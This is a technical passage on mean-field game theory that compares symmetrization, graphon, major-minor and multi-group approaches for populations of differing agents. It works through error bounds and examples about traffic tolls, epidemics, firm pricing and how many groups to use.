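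Suppose there are two cars and a lorry, and the lorry takes up as much room as two cars. A driver's delay on road A equals the room that the other vehicles take up there. If one other vehicle is on A, a car driver's delay is 1 if that vehicle is the other car and 2 if it is the lorry, so the average is 1.5. The lorry driver's delay with one other vehicle on A is always 1, because both of the others are cars.

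The symmetrized reward is defined only for distributions that N − 1 other agents can form. With two others, the share on A can be 0, 1/2 or 1, but a mean-field game needs a reward for every share. Yardim and He fill the gaps with the Kirszbraun–Valentine theorem, which guarantees an extension that is no more sensitive to changes in the distribution than the original function. For rewards, one such extension is

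R(μ) = min over ν of [ R(ν) + L · ‖μ − ν‖ ]

where ν runs over the distributions that the finite population can form and L is the Lipschitz constant on those distributions.

Finally, Yardim and He average the extended rewards over all N agents. In the example, one other vehicle on A causes an average delay of (1.5 + 1.5 + 1)/3 = 4/3, and two cause 8/3. Every vehicle therefore counts as 4/3 of a car in the induced game, and the delay is 8x/3 if a share x of the other vehicles is on A. They treat the dynamics the same way, averaging the probabilities of each next state.

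Two numbers measure the error this process introduces. β is the largest difference between any agent's real reward and the averaged one, over all possible arrangements of the other agents. α is the corresponding difference for next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. In the example, β is 2/3, because a car driver who shares A with only the lorry has a delay of 2, but the model predicts 4/3. If all agents are alike and anonymous, both numbers are zero. Every finite game has some α and β, so the construction always works, but its solution is a good guide to the real game only if α and β are small.

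Averaging the dynamics can distort even the total behaviour of the population. Suppose all agents start out ill, and half recover with probability 0.1 per day and the other half with probability 0.5. After five days, 31% are still ill. In the averaged model, every agent recovers with probability 0.3 per day, and only 17% are still ill after five days. The averaged model has no types, so it can't represent the fact that the agents who remain ill are mostly those who recover slowly.

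Cont and Hu also replace differing agents with an average one, but they average parameters, while Yardim and He average the reward functions. Both methods give the same result in the pricing game, where rewards are linear in the cost coefficients. The results differ when rewards are nonlinear in a parameter. For example, if half of the agents have θ = 0, half have θ = 2, and rewards include the term θ², averaging the parameter makes that term 1² = 1, while averaging the rewards makes it (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

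Averaging has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know the types or write down a model. Going through every possible reassignment would be impossible even for 100 agents, but Yardim and He prove that a learning algorithm can estimate a policy's value in the induced game from simulations of the original N agents, with an error that depends on N, α and β.

### Networks and graphons

In all the constructions so far, agents respond to whole groups or to everyone. On a network, two agents with identical preferences may face different surroundings because they have different contacts. Let w_ij be the strength of agent j's influence on agent i. Agent i then responds to

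(1/N) · Σ w_ij · 1[agent j is in state s], summed over all agents j

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Laurière calls this the neighbourhood mean field. It need not add up to 1 over all states, since an agent with few contacts is exposed to little of anything.

To take the limit, the model gives each agent a label u between 0 and 1 and replaces the weights with a graphon, a symmetric function W(u, v) that describes how strongly agents with labels u and v influence each other. An agent with label u responds to

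∫ W(u, v) · μᵛ(s) dv

where μᵛ is the distribution of states for label v. Every label has its own policy, its own distribution and, if necessary, its own rewards and dynamics. If W is constant on rectangular blocks and agents in the same block are alike, the graphon game reduces to a game between groups.

For example, suppose that people decide whether to go out during an epidemic. Staying at home is worth 0. Going out is worth 0.2 minus the share of the population who are both out and in contact with that person. People with labels u and v are in contact with probability W(u, v) = 1 − max(u, v), so someone with label 0 is in contact with half of the population, and someone with label 0.9 with less than a tenth.

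In the graphon equilibrium, people with labels above 0.37 go out and the others stay at home. Those who stay at home would have an exposure of exactly 0.2 if they went out, so they would gain nothing by going out. Those who do go out have less exposure. A model without the network would give everyone the average number of contacts, a third of the population, and everyone would go out with probability 0.6. Under that policy, a real person with almost no contacts could gain 0.08 by always going out.

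A finite network adds sampling error. If 1,000 people form contacts at random with these probabilities, someone who stays at home has about 200 contacts who go out, give or take 11. A person who knew they had unusually few such contacts could gain about 0.01 by going out.

*Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) proves an approximation theorem for games in discrete time. The theorem assumes Lipschitz conditions and a network that approaches the graphon as it grows, meaning that the density of links between any two large sets of agents approaches the model's value. Then for any ε and p above zero, in a large enough population, at least a share 1 − p of the agents can gain no more than ε by deviating from the graphon equilibrium. The theorem leaves out a small share of agents because the density of links between large sets only weakly constrains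 any one agent's contacts.

Yardim and He credit Parise and Ozdaglar (2019) with an explicit error bound for graphon games. Qiao (2025), in *Heterogeneous Mean Field Games and Local Well-posedness*, works in continuous time and lets each agent respond in a general way to a collection of distributions, one for each label. This covers several earlier definitions of a graphon game, which differed in whether agents respond to others' actual states or to their distributions, and in whether the total is rescaled. Qiao proves that the equilibrium is unique if the horizon is short enough, and that it is an approximate equilibrium of the N-player game if that game's rewards and dynamics are close to those of the limit.

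Laurière cites a result by François Delarue for networks in which every pair of agents has the same probability of being linked. As the population grows, the game approaches an ordinary mean-field game with no network, because all agents end up with similar surroundings.

A modeller can also turn a graphon game into an ordinary mean-field game by making the label part of the state. Laurière warns that this may require functions to be smoother than necessary. For instance, a graphon made of blocks jumps at the edge of each block, so it violates a Lipschitz condition in the label, even though the equivalent game between groups may be well behaved.

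### Why sparse networks don't fit

Graphons describe dense networks, where each agent's number of contacts grows in proportion to N. Many real networks are sparse. A person may have ten close friends whether they live in a town of ten thousand or a city of ten million.

If everyone has ten contacts, the total influence on each agent in the formula above is at most 10/N times the largest weight, which goes to zero as N grows. The limiting graphon is therefore zero everywhere, and the model contains no interaction. Dividing by the number of contacts instead of N keeps the interaction, but the noise in the contacts' choices doesn't average out as the population grows. If each contact chooses between two roads by coin toss, the share on road A among ten contacts has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, however large the population is. An agent's contacts may also influence each other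 or react to the agent's own choices, so their behaviour isn't independent.

The number of contacts therefore matters more than the number of agents. In a network of 10,000 agents with 100 contacts each, an agent's surroundings fluctuate about as much as a whole population of 100.

Qiao mentions two approaches to sparse networks. The first compares networks by the surroundings of a typical agent instead of by the density of links between large sets. Its limit is still a random network with individual neighbours, which is much harder to work with than a single distribution. The second uses the structure of particular kinds of network.

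### One influential agent

Averaging poorly represents agents that remain important however large the population is, such as a central bank or a dominant manufacturer. Suppose one firm changes every other firm's reward by 0.5 when it chooses the first of two actions. Symmetrization spreads that influence evenly over all firms, so the averaged reward changes by 0.5 times the share of firms choosing the first action, while the real change is either 0 or 0.5. Yardim and He therefore rule out dominant players by requiring that one agent's effect on another be at most of order 1/N.

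The alternative is to model the influential agent, or "major player", separately and treat only the others, the "minor players", as a crowd. The major player's random shocks make the mean field random, as the weather did in the earlier example, so minor players need policies that respond to the major player's situation as well as their own.

The definition of equilibrium also has to change. A minor player can take the mean field as given when considering a deviation, but the major player can't, because its actions change the crowd's distribution even if every minor player keeps the same policy. Laurière therefore defines a major–minor equilibrium in terms of policies. The major player's policy must be optimal given the crowd's policy, accounting for the major player's own effect on the crowd's distribution.

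If the major player commits first, as leader, and the others choose their policy in response, as followers, the result is a Stackelberg game. When the leader's choice allows several equilibria among the followers, the modeller must assume which one will occur. Laurière uses the one that is best for the leader, but notes that a pessimistic version with the worst one is equally possible.

Mean-field solutions still approximate the finite game in many such models. Bensoussan and colleagues compare the known rates. For games with major and minor players, they cite a rate of N^(−1/(d+4)), where d is the dimension of a minor player's state. For a leader and followers without delays, another result gives N^(−1/d) if d is above 4 and the leader's noise has constant strength. With a million agents and d = 6, these rates are 0.25 and 0.1, ignoring constants. A rate of 1/√N is again possible when agents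 interact through averages, for instance in a game where the major player does not affect how the minor players' states change.

Computation is less advanced. Methods exist for linear dynamics with quadratic costs and for discrete-time games with finitely many states. Laurière knows of none for general major–minor games in continuous time with continuous states.

If the influential agent follows a known plan, much of this difficulty disappears. In Fiechtner and Blanchet's model, the index funds' trades stay large relative to the market while each trader becomes small, so the funds have the same effect as a major player. But instead of optimising, the funds buy and sell fixed quantities at a constant rate over a short period, and only the quantities are unknown before the announcement. Each trader therefore needs only one schedule for the time before the announcement and one for each possible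 outcome.

A model can include several influential agents, and the minor agents can be divided into groups or connected through a graphon. But the minor agents then have to respond to the state of every influential agent. If ten large firms can each be in ten states, there are ten billion combinations, so modeling large firms individually is practical for a market with one or two of them but not for one with dozens.

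## How much error do differences between agents add?

Treating differing agents as identical gives some of them the wrong policy, and unlike sampling noise, this error doesn't average out as the population grows. Its size depends on how the agents differ. Following the group's policy mainly hurts the agent itself if only its rewards are unusual, but agents with unusual dynamics also change the distribution of states that everyone else responds to.

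### A toll and a rebate

Suppose the travel time on each of two roads equals that road's share of the traffic. Half of the drivers pay a toll on road A worth δ units of travel time, and the other half receive a rebate of δ there. The tolls and rebates average to zero, so the two roads are identical in a model that replaces every driver with the average one. In that model's equilibrium, each driver chooses each road with probability 1/2.

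With N real drivers, a driver's expected travel time is then 1/2 + 1/(2N) on either road. Drivers who pay the toll would save δ/2 by always taking B, and drivers who receive the rebate would gain δ/2 by always taking A. Every driver therefore has an exploitability of exactly δ/2 for any N. Adding drivers does not reduce this exploitability, because the finite-population error in this game is zero.

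No other common policy does better. If everyone takes A with probability p, traffic makes A slower than B by y = (N − 1)(2p − 1)/N on average. When y lies between −δ and δ, toll payers gain p(δ + y) by always taking B, and rebate receivers gain (1 − p)(δ − y) by always taking A. The average gain is

[δ + (2p − 1) · y] / 2

This is at least δ/2, because 2p − 1 and y have the same sign. When y lies outside that range, all drivers prefer the same road and the average gain is even larger. The averaged model therefore gives the best policy that all drivers could share, and the remaining error comes from requiring them to use the same policy.

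With two groups, the error disappears. Toll payers all take B and rebate receivers all take A, so each road carries half the traffic. Any agent who switched roads would be worse off by δ and would also meet 1/N more traffic, so this is an exact equilibrium of the N-agent game for every even N.

A larger population can make the averaged policy worse. In the original two-road game, where B costs 2(1 − x), suppose half the drivers pay a toll of 0.05 on A and the other half receive a rebate of 0.05. In the averaged model, every driver still takes A with probability 2/3.

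| Drivers | Toll payer's possible gain | Rebate receiver's possible gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

A driver's own car slows B more than A, which makes A better by 1/N. With 20 drivers, that advantage exactly offsets the toll. With more drivers, the advantage shrinks while the toll stays the same, so the average gain rises back towards δ/2. General bounds add the two kinds of error together because they must hold for every game, but in a particular game the errors can partly cancel.

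### Splitting the error

Cont and Hu prove a bound of this kind for games with many steps and several groups. Suppose that a solver has found policies for the multi-population mean-field game and every real agent adopts its group's policy. In outline, their theorem is

average exploitability ≤ ε₀ + F + C_R · √(average of ρᵢ²) + C_P · (largest τᵢ)

ε₀ is the mean-field exploitability that remains after solving, averaged over groups and starting states as described earlier. It is zero for an exact mean-field equilibrium. F is the finite-population error. It depends on how far each group's empirical distribution is from its mean field, so it shrinks as the groups grow, at a rate that depends on the dimension of the states and actions.

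The last two terms make up the heterogeneity error. The reward gap ρᵢ is the largest difference between agent i's real reward and its reward under its group's model, over all states and actions of the whole population. The transition gap τᵢ is the corresponding distance between next-state probabilities. The constants C_R and C_P depend on the horizon and on how sensitive the group models are. Neither term contains a factor that shrinks with N.

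The theorem requires the following:

- States and actions come from compact sets, which may be finite lists or closed, bounded ranges of numbers.
- The group models satisfy Lipschitz conditions, so their rewards and transition probabilities change at a limited rate with an agent's own state and action and with each group's distribution.
- Given everyone's current state and action, agents move independently.
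- Policies depend only on the time and the agent's own state, and change with that state at a limited rate.
- Each agent's starting state is fixed and known.

The theorem holds even if the real agents aren't anonymous. If a firm depends on one particular supplier, its real reward differs from any function of the population's distribution, and ρᵢ includes that difference. The bound may then be too large to be useful.

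### The game in between

Cont and Hu separate the two errors by introducing a game between the real game and the mean-field game. It has the same N agents and starting states as the real game, but each agent has the rewards and dynamics of its group's model, so agents in a group differ only in where they start.

The comparison with the real game uses a coupling, which runs both games side by side with the same random numbers. Both games start in the same states and use the same policies. As long as an agent is in the same state in both games, it takes the same action in both. It can still move to different states, either because its real dynamics differ from the group's or because the crowds in the two games already differ.

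With finitely many states, the argument reduces to one inequality. Let g_h be the largest probability, over all agents, that an agent is in different states in the two copies at step h. Let τ be the largest τᵢ, measured in total variation, and let κ be the rate at which transition probabilities change with the share of the crowd that is out of place. Then

g_{h+1} ≤ (1 + κ) · g_h + τ

An agent may already be in different states, with probability at most g_h. If not, its own unusual dynamics separate the copies with probability at most τ, and the mismatch in the crowd does so with probability at most κ · g_h. Both copies start out identical, so g₀ = 0 and

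g_h ≤ τ · [(1 + κ)^h − 1] / κ

Adding up a recursion in this way is called a discrete Grönwall argument. For continuous states, the average distance between an agent's states in the two copies replaces the probability. This version needs the limit on how fast policies change, which ensures that an agent in a slightly different state behaves only slightly differently.

Now suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and change at rate λ with the share of the crowd that is out of place. At step h, agent i's expected rewards in the two games differ by at most ρᵢ + (1 + λ) · g_h. Over H steps, its values therefore differ by at most

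Δᵢ = H · ρᵢ + (1 + λ) · (g₀ + … + g_{H−1})

The same estimate holds if agent i deviates, provided it uses the same deviation in both copies. In the worst case, deviating is worth Δᵢ more in the real game than in the intermediate game, and staying is worth Δᵢ less. Agent i's exploitability is therefore at most 2Δᵢ higher in the real game than in the intermediate game.

The remaining step compares a finite population with an infinite one that has the same rules, much as for identical agents. The fixed starting states make this slightly easier. The initial shares in the model are the actual shares, so noise enters only later, when agents randomise or move at random. But members of a group that start in different states have different chances of being in each state later on, so the proof needs an estimate for independent draws from several distributions instead of one.

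Finally, the proof averages over agents. In the mean-field model, an agent's possible gain depends only on its group and starting state. The model uses the actual share of the N agents in each group and starting state, so the average of their possible gains is exactly ε₀.

Before averaging, the proof bounds each agent's gain separately. If the solver has found an exact equilibrium, no agent can gain in the mean-field game from any starting state in the population, so agent i can gain at most the finite-population error plus 2Δᵢ. This bound is smaller for an agent with a small reward gap, even if the average over the population is larger.

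### Reward differences and transition differences

The reward gap in Δᵢ appears only in agent i's own bound. If one driver pays a toll that the model leaves out, the other drivers' costs don't change as long as that driver sticks to the assigned policy. Averaging exploitability over all agents therefore averages the reward gaps too. Cont and Hu then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an average of non-negative numbers is at most their root-mean-square, the square root of the average of their squares. Squares are more convenient for choosing the groups.

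The root-mean-square gives more weight to outliers than the plain average does, but much less than the maximum does. If one driver in a population of 100 pays an unmodelled toll of 3, the average gap is 0.03, the root-mean-square is 0.3 and the maximum is 3. Population growth lowers the root-mean-square only when it makes the unusual agents a smaller share of the population. With 10,000 drivers and still only one paying the toll, the root-mean-square falls to 0.03, but if 1% of drivers pay it, the root-mean-square stays at 0.3 for any population size.

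Transition gaps spread from one agent to another. An agent that moves differently from its model ends up in a different state, which changes the distribution that all the others face, and so changes their rewards and moves. Because the recursion for g_h carries every agent's mismatch into everyone else's, it uses the largest τᵢ for all agents.

In the earlier illness example, with daily recovery rates of 0.1 and 0.5, 31% of people are still ill after five days, but the model with the average rate of 0.3 predicts 17%. Suppose everyone then decides whether to attend an event worth 0.25 minus the share of people who are ill, or stay at home, which is worth 0. The model predicts that attending is worth 0.08, so its policy is to attend. The real value is −0.06, so everyone would do better to stay at home, even a person whose own daily recovery rate is exactly 0.3, as the model assumes.

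However, using the worst agent gives a cautious bound. When each agent has the same small weight in the crowd, one can average the recursion over all agents instead of taking the maximum. This gives the same inequality for the expected share of agents out of place, with the average τᵢ instead of the largest. One agent with completely different dynamics among 10,000 then adds at most 0.0001 per step to the mismatch in the crowd. In the worst-agent version, its transition gap of 1 counts in full, so increasing the population to a million wouldn't reduce the bound.

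### Approximate symmetry

Yardim and He start from the single induced game, in which every agent has the average rewards and dynamics of the real agents. They call the real game α,β-symmetric if each agent's next-state probabilities differ from the averaged ones by at most α, summed over all next states, and each agent's reward differs from the averaged one by at most β. Both α and β also include departures from anonymity, such as a dependence on one particular neighbour.

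Their theorem covers every agent individually. If all agents use an equilibrium policy of the induced game, the largest exploitability in the real game is at most of order

1/√N + α + β

The toll example is a congestion game with agent-specific rewards, a class that Yardim and He use to illustrate approximate symmetry. There are no dynamics, so α = 0. The averaged model has no toll, and each driver's real cost on A differs from it by δ, so β = δ. In the explicit bound, β contributes 2βH over H steps, which is 2δ here because each driver makes only one decision. The reward part of the other bound is also 2δ, since every driver has the same reward gap and the root-mean-square gap is therefore δ. The true value is δ/2.

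The two bounds differ widely when a few agents are very different from the rest. In the example where one of the 100 drivers has a toll of 3, the averaged model charges every driver 0.03, so β is 2.97 and the guarantee is no better than about 5.9. The root-mean-square term contributes only 0.6. The earlier exact calculation for this population, which left the toll out of the model, gave a largest gain of about 1 and an average gain of 0.013. Only the bound of about 5.9 covers the driver with the toll, because the bound of 0.6 limits just the average gain.

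| | Cont and Hu | Yardim and He |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Several groups | One group |
| States and actions | Compact sets, including continuous ones | Finite sets |
| Starting states | Fixed, and may differ between agents | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Exploitability | Average over agents | Largest over agents |
| Reward differences | Root-mean-square | Worst agent |
| Transition differences | Worst agent | Worst agent |

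A bound on the largest exploitability is less of an improvement over a bound on the average when agents draw their starting states at random. Suppose a solver stops with a policy that is optimal except from one starting state, where an agent could gain 1, and that 1% of agents start there. If starting states are fixed, those agents each have an exploitability of 1, so the maximum is 1 and the average is 0.01. If every agent instead has a 1% chance of drawing the bad state, every agent's exploitability is 0.01, and so is the maximum, although an agent that draws the bad state could still gain 1.

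Djete and Touzi require the gain to be small for each agent and each starting state separately, as described earlier, but they assume a symmetric game. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that also differ in their rewards or dynamics, unless the modeller includes those differences in the state.

That approach also works with α and β. If the state includes whether a driver pays the toll or receives the rebate, all drivers follow the same rules and β falls to zero. But the number of toll payers is then random in the theorem, so groups with fixed starting states are a better model when a city knows exactly how many drivers pay.

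### How loose the bounds are

In the toll example, the guarantee of 2δ is four times the true error, which is rather good for a general theorem. It also scales correctly, because the true error is proportional to δ. In many games, small differences add far less error than that.

This happens because, in a mean-field equilibrium with randomised choices, both roads are equally good for the average driver, so any toll, however small, makes a real driver prefer one road. If road B took 3 units longer, everyone would take A, with a travel time of 1 instead of at least 3 on B. Tolls and rebates of up to 2 would then change nobody's best choice, so the exploitability would be zero, although the bound would still be 2δ.

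When agents choose a quantity, an agent that makes the average agent's best choice typically loses an amount that grows with the square of its difference from the average. In a simplified version of the pricing game, without stocks or orders, a firm that produces q earns (p − c₀)q − c₁q² per step. If its c₀ differs from the average by e but it produces the amount that is best for the average firm, it earns e²/(4c₁) less per step than it could.

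If c₁ = 0.1, the price exceeds the average c₀ by 1, and values of c₀ are spread evenly within 0.1 of the average, the average firm produces 5 units and earns 2.5 per step, or 50 over 20 steps. Treating all firms as average costs each of them about 0.17 in total. The bound is much larger because it covers every permitted output. If firms can produce up to 10 units, the root-mean-square reward gap is 0.58 per step. Doubling this gap and adding it up over 20 steps gives a bound of 23, almost half of a firm's earnings, while the true loss is a third of one percent.

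Halving the spread of costs halves the bound but cuts the loss to a quarter. A modeller who uses the bound to judge whether a group's agents are similar enough will therefore tend to require more similarity than is necessary in such a game. The bound can still help compare groupings, since a grouping with a lower bound usually has less variation within its groups.

Averaging the dynamics is also often less harmful than the bounds suggest, because agents that are faster than average offset slower ones. On the first day of the illness, the two halves of the population recover at an average rate of 0.3, so the model predicts the total correctly. An error appears only as the slow half makes up a growing share of those still ill, and it never exceeds about 16 percentage points. A bound that adds up absolute gaps of 0.2 per day reaches 100 points on the fifth day.

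### Longer games

A longer horizon also affects reward differences and transition differences differently. Reward differences can add error at every step, but the error doesn't compound, so it totals at most 2βH. If rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent can earn at most H, so the bound is a fraction 2β of that maximum for a game of any length.

Differences in transitions accumulate over the steps of the game. Yardim and He's explicit constants include a term 2H²α, which exceeds H, the largest possible total reward, when α is above 1/(2H). For a game with 50 steps, the bound can be informative only if α is below 0.01. With two states, this means that each agent's chance of moving to a given state must be within half a percentage point of the average. In the illness example, α is 0.4, and over five steps the term comes to 20, four times the largest possible total reward.

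The crowd's response to such differences adds another error term, which depends on how much one step of the dynamics stretches the distance between two populations. If the step shrinks or preserves that distance, the coefficient of α grows only as a power of H. If the step stretches it, the coefficient of α can grow exponentially in H, while the coefficient of β remains linear.

The constants of Cont and Hu likewise grow with the horizon through the Grönwall argument. The inequality for g_h gives an idea of how fast such growth can be. If τ = 0.01 and the crowd has no effect on how agents move (κ = 0), the chance that an agent is out of place after 20 steps is at most 0.2. The bound rises to 0.57 with κ = 0.1 and to about 66 with κ = 0.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

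Better proofs could reduce these constants but couldn't remove the exponential growth from every game. Yardim and He cite lower bounds from Yardim, Goldman and He, who use a six-state game that magnifies any imbalance between Left and Right. In that game, a larger population of identical agents delays the failure of the mean-field approximation but doesn't prevent it.

Differences between agents remove even that delay. Suppose that 1% of the agents in the six-state game ignore the majority and always go Left, and that the modeller bases the representative agent on the other 99%. From an even split, the share on Left rises to 50.5% after one round, 54.5% after two and 85.8% after three, and in the fourth round everyone is on Left. This takes four rounds however many agents there are, whereas a trillion identical agents would typically stay within two percentage points of an even split for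 five rounds. Once everyone is on Left, an agent that follows the model's policy and tosses a coin loses half a unit of reward per step.

Averaging the dynamics would correct this mistake. In the six-state game, an agent's next side doesn't depend on its current one, so a model that includes the unusual 1% of agents in the right proportion reproduces the real shares exactly and predicts the collapse. But α would still be nonzero, because the unusual agents differ from the average.

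## Into how many groups should the population be divided?

Dividing the population into more groups makes the agents within each group more similar, which lowers the heterogeneity error. But each group then has fewer members, so its distribution fluctuates more and the bound on the finite-population error rises. The best number of groups depends on the population's size and how much its members differ.

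### Two kinds of firm

Cont and Hu work out the simplest case in their pricing game. A share α of the N firms pays one price for raw material and the rest pay another, so the cost coefficient c₂ takes two values that differ by Δ. (This α is unrelated to the α in approximate symmetry.) All other costs are equal across firms. A modeller can use one group and give every firm the average c₂, or use two groups and represent both kinds of firm exactly.

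Ignoring constants, the distribution of a group with m members is about 1/√m away from its mean field. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives

α/√(αN) + (1 − α)/√((1 − α)N) = (√α + √(1 − α)) / √N

With a single group, the finite-population bound would be 1/√N. In a large market, splitting the firms into two groups multiplies this bound by √α + √(1 − α), where α is one kind's share of firms. This factor is largest, at 1.41, when the two groups are equal. It is 1.26 if one kind makes up 10% of firms and 1.09 if it makes up 1%.

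The two-group model has no heterogeneity error. In the single-group model, the first kind's c₂ is (1 − α)Δ away from the average and the second kind's is αΔ away, which gives a root-mean-square difference of √(α(1 − α)) · Δ. The coefficient multiplies a firm's regular and emergency orders, which together are at most h_max + q_max, the largest permitted order plus the largest permitted output. Over the T + 1 steps of the game, the heterogeneity error is therefore

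2(T + 1)(h_max + q_max) · √(α(1 − α)) · Δ

This doesn't shrink as firms enter the market, so above some population size two groups must have the better bound. Write B for 2(T + 1)(h_max + q_max) and A/√N for the single group's finite-population bound. The threshold that Cont and Hu derive is

N* = A² / [B² · α(1 − α) · Δ²]

Halving the price difference quadruples N*, and N* is about 25 times as large when one kind makes up 1% of firms as when it makes up half. Above N*, the single group's heterogeneity error exceeds its finite-population bound, so its total is more than twice that bound, while the two-group model's total never exceeds twice that bound. The market doesn't have to be larger than N* for two groups to have the better bound. With equal halves, splitting a large market adds only 41% to the finite-population bound, so two groups have the better bound from about a sixth of N*, if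 not earlier.

Even so, N* can be very large. Suppose firms hold up to 10 units of stock, produce and order up to 5 units per step, and play for 10 steps. Costs lie between 0 and 1, Δ is 0.2, the two kinds are equally common, the demand level equals the baseline supply, and the elasticity is 1/2. If the horizon-dependent constant in A is 1, N* is about 30 million firms.

A market with 1,000 firms may still need more than one group. N* is where two upper bounds on the error cross, and the actual errors may cross at a much smaller N. In the earlier example with tolls and rebates, two groups were more accurate than one for every even N.

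### The representative agent in economics

Economists call a single-group model a representative-agent model, and in many models of whole economies one consumer stands for all consumers. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that this agent "deserves a decent burial". Cont and Hu address the question quantitatively, and their bounds imply that a representative firm is hardest to justify in large markets with clearly different kinds of firm.

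One of Kirman's objections is that a representative agent may match a population's total behaviour today and still react differently to a policy change. This can happen in the earlier example where drivers' detours to road A are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose the city charges everyone who uses A a toll worth 0.3 units of travel time.

| Model | Share on A before the toll | Share on A after the toll | Average possible gain after the toll |
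|---|---|---|---|
| Every driver's own detour | 50% | 42.5% | 0 |
| One group | 50% | 40.0% | 0.125 |
| Two groups | 50% | 48.3% | 0.031 |
| Four groups | 50% | 44.2% | 0.008 |
| Ten groups | 50% | 41.7% | 0.001 |

The last column shows what real drivers could gain in a very large population if they followed each model's policy. The single-group model overstates the toll's effect by a third. With two groups, the possible gain is a quarter of what it is with one, but the model predicts the toll's effect on traffic much worse. A city would therefore prefer two groups to one for giving drivers route advice, but would need at least four to forecast traffic.

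Kirman also points out that a representative consumer can prefer one situation to another even though every person it represents prefers the other. Michael Jerison gave a numerical example in 1984 with two consumers, each with a fixed share of total income. Bounds on exploitability don't address this objection, because they limit how much anyone could gain by deviating, while the objection is about how to judge outcomes.

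His other objections concern the agent's existence and how to test it. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu showed that individuals' rational behaviour puts very few restrictions on total demand. An economy may therefore have several equilibria, or unstable ones, which a model with one textbook consumer excludes by assumption. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that an agent whose preferences have the same structure as the population's exists only under strong restrictions, including that individual utility be linear in what people receive. When a representative-agent model fails an empirical test, economists can't tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or only the assumption that one agent is enough.

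Dividing the population into groups addresses some of these objections, since a tax on one kind of firm can then affect only that kind. But Kirman wanted economists to study direct interaction between individuals, and agents in a multi-population mean-field game still respond only to distributions.

### Many types and K-means

When each firm has its own costs, there are no obvious groups. Cont and Hu consider agents with the same dynamics whose rewards depend on a parameter vector θᵢ and change by at most w for each unit of distance between two vectors. If agent i is in group k, and the group's representative has the average parameters θ̂ₖ, then the agent's reward gap is at most w · ‖θᵢ − θ̂ₖ‖. The heterogeneity error is therefore at most a constant times

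√( (1/N) · Σ ‖θᵢ − θ̂ₖ‖² ), summed over all agents i, with k the group of agent i

For a fixed number of groups, this is smallest when the grouping minimises the sum of squared distances from agents to their group averages, which is the objective of K-means clustering, a standard statistical method. The usual algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each agent to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its agents, and repeats until nothing changes. No step can increase the sum, but the algorithm may stop at a grouping that isn't the best, so users typically run it from several starting points.

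The units matter because K-means gives a difference of 0.1 the same weight in every coefficient. In the pricing game with outputs of up to 5, a difference of 0.1 in c₀ changes the reward by at most 0.5, but the same difference in c₁, which multiplies the square of output, changes it by up to 2.5. Scaling each coefficient before clustering by the largest quantity it can multiply corrects for this.

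If θ is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best way to divide a large population into K groups is to cut that range into K intervals of equal width. The standard deviation of θ within each group is then 1/(K√12), or about 0.29/K, so the heterogeneity error falls as 1/K.

Meanwhile, each group has N/K members. If states and actions are continuous with d dimensions in total, and d is at least 3, the finite-population bound is of order (K/N)^(1/d). Setting this equal to 1/K gives

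K = N^(1/(d + 1))

For d = 3, this is N^(1/4), or 10 groups for 10,000 agents. With finitely many states and actions, the finite-population bound is of order √(K/N). The same calculation then gives K = N^(1/3), or about 22 groups. The table shows both cases for 10,000 agents, with all constants set to 1.

| Groups | Heterogeneity error | Finite-population error, d = 3 | Total, d = 3 | Finite-population error, finite states | Total, finite states |
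|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 22 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Going from one group to five removes most of the error, and any number from about 10 to 50 is nearly as good as the best choice. The constants in the error bounds matter more than the exact number chosen within that range. If the constant in the finite-population bound is ten times the one in the heterogeneity error, the number of groups that balances the two errors falls from 10 to about 2 for d = 3, and from 22 to about 5 for finite state spaces.

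The number of groups needed also depends on how many parameters vary. If all five cost coefficients in the pricing game vary independently, halving the heterogeneity error takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many groups. For finite states, the two errors are then equal at N^(5/7) groups. With 10,000 firms, that means about 720 groups of 14, and each error is still 0.27.

### Choosing the groups and their number together

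K-means needs to know K in advance and ignores the finite-population error. For smaller populations, Cont and Hu write the choice of groups as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The variable wᵢₖ is 1 if agent i belongs to group k and 0 otherwise. The program minimises

b₁ · √( Σ dᵢₖ² ) + b₂ · Σ yₖ

where b₁ and b₂ are constants from the error bounds, yₖ is the square root of group k's size and dᵢₖ is agent i's distance from the centre cₖ of its own group. To keep other groups' centres from counting, the program requires that dᵢₖ be at least 0 and that

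dᵢₖ ≥ ‖θᵢ − cₖ‖ − 2D(1 − wᵢₖ)

All parameters and centres lie within distance D of the origin, so no two are more than 2D apart. If agent i is not in group k, the right-hand side is therefore at most zero and dᵢₖ can be zero. Groups may be empty, so solving the program also determines the number of groups, up to a maximum K.

With p parameters per agent, the program has 2NK + K(p + 1) + 1 variables. For 1,000 firms, up to ten groups and five cost coefficients, that makes 20,061 variables, of which 10,000 are yes-or-no choices. Cont and Hu say that numerical solvers can handle the program efficiently, but that may not hold at this size. If b₂ is zero, the program reduces to K-means, which is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every large case quickly. Solvers also usually begin by allowing fractional assignments, to find a limit on how good any grouping could be.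 If every firm belongs half to one group and half to another, all the distances dᵢₖ can be zero, so this first step gives no useful lower bound on the heterogeneity error.

Each method minimises an upper bound on exploitability rather than exploitability itself. In the toll table, the average possible gain falls as 1/K², faster than the bound's 1/K, because only drivers in the group that randomises can be on the wrong road.

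### Do small groups really cost accuracy?

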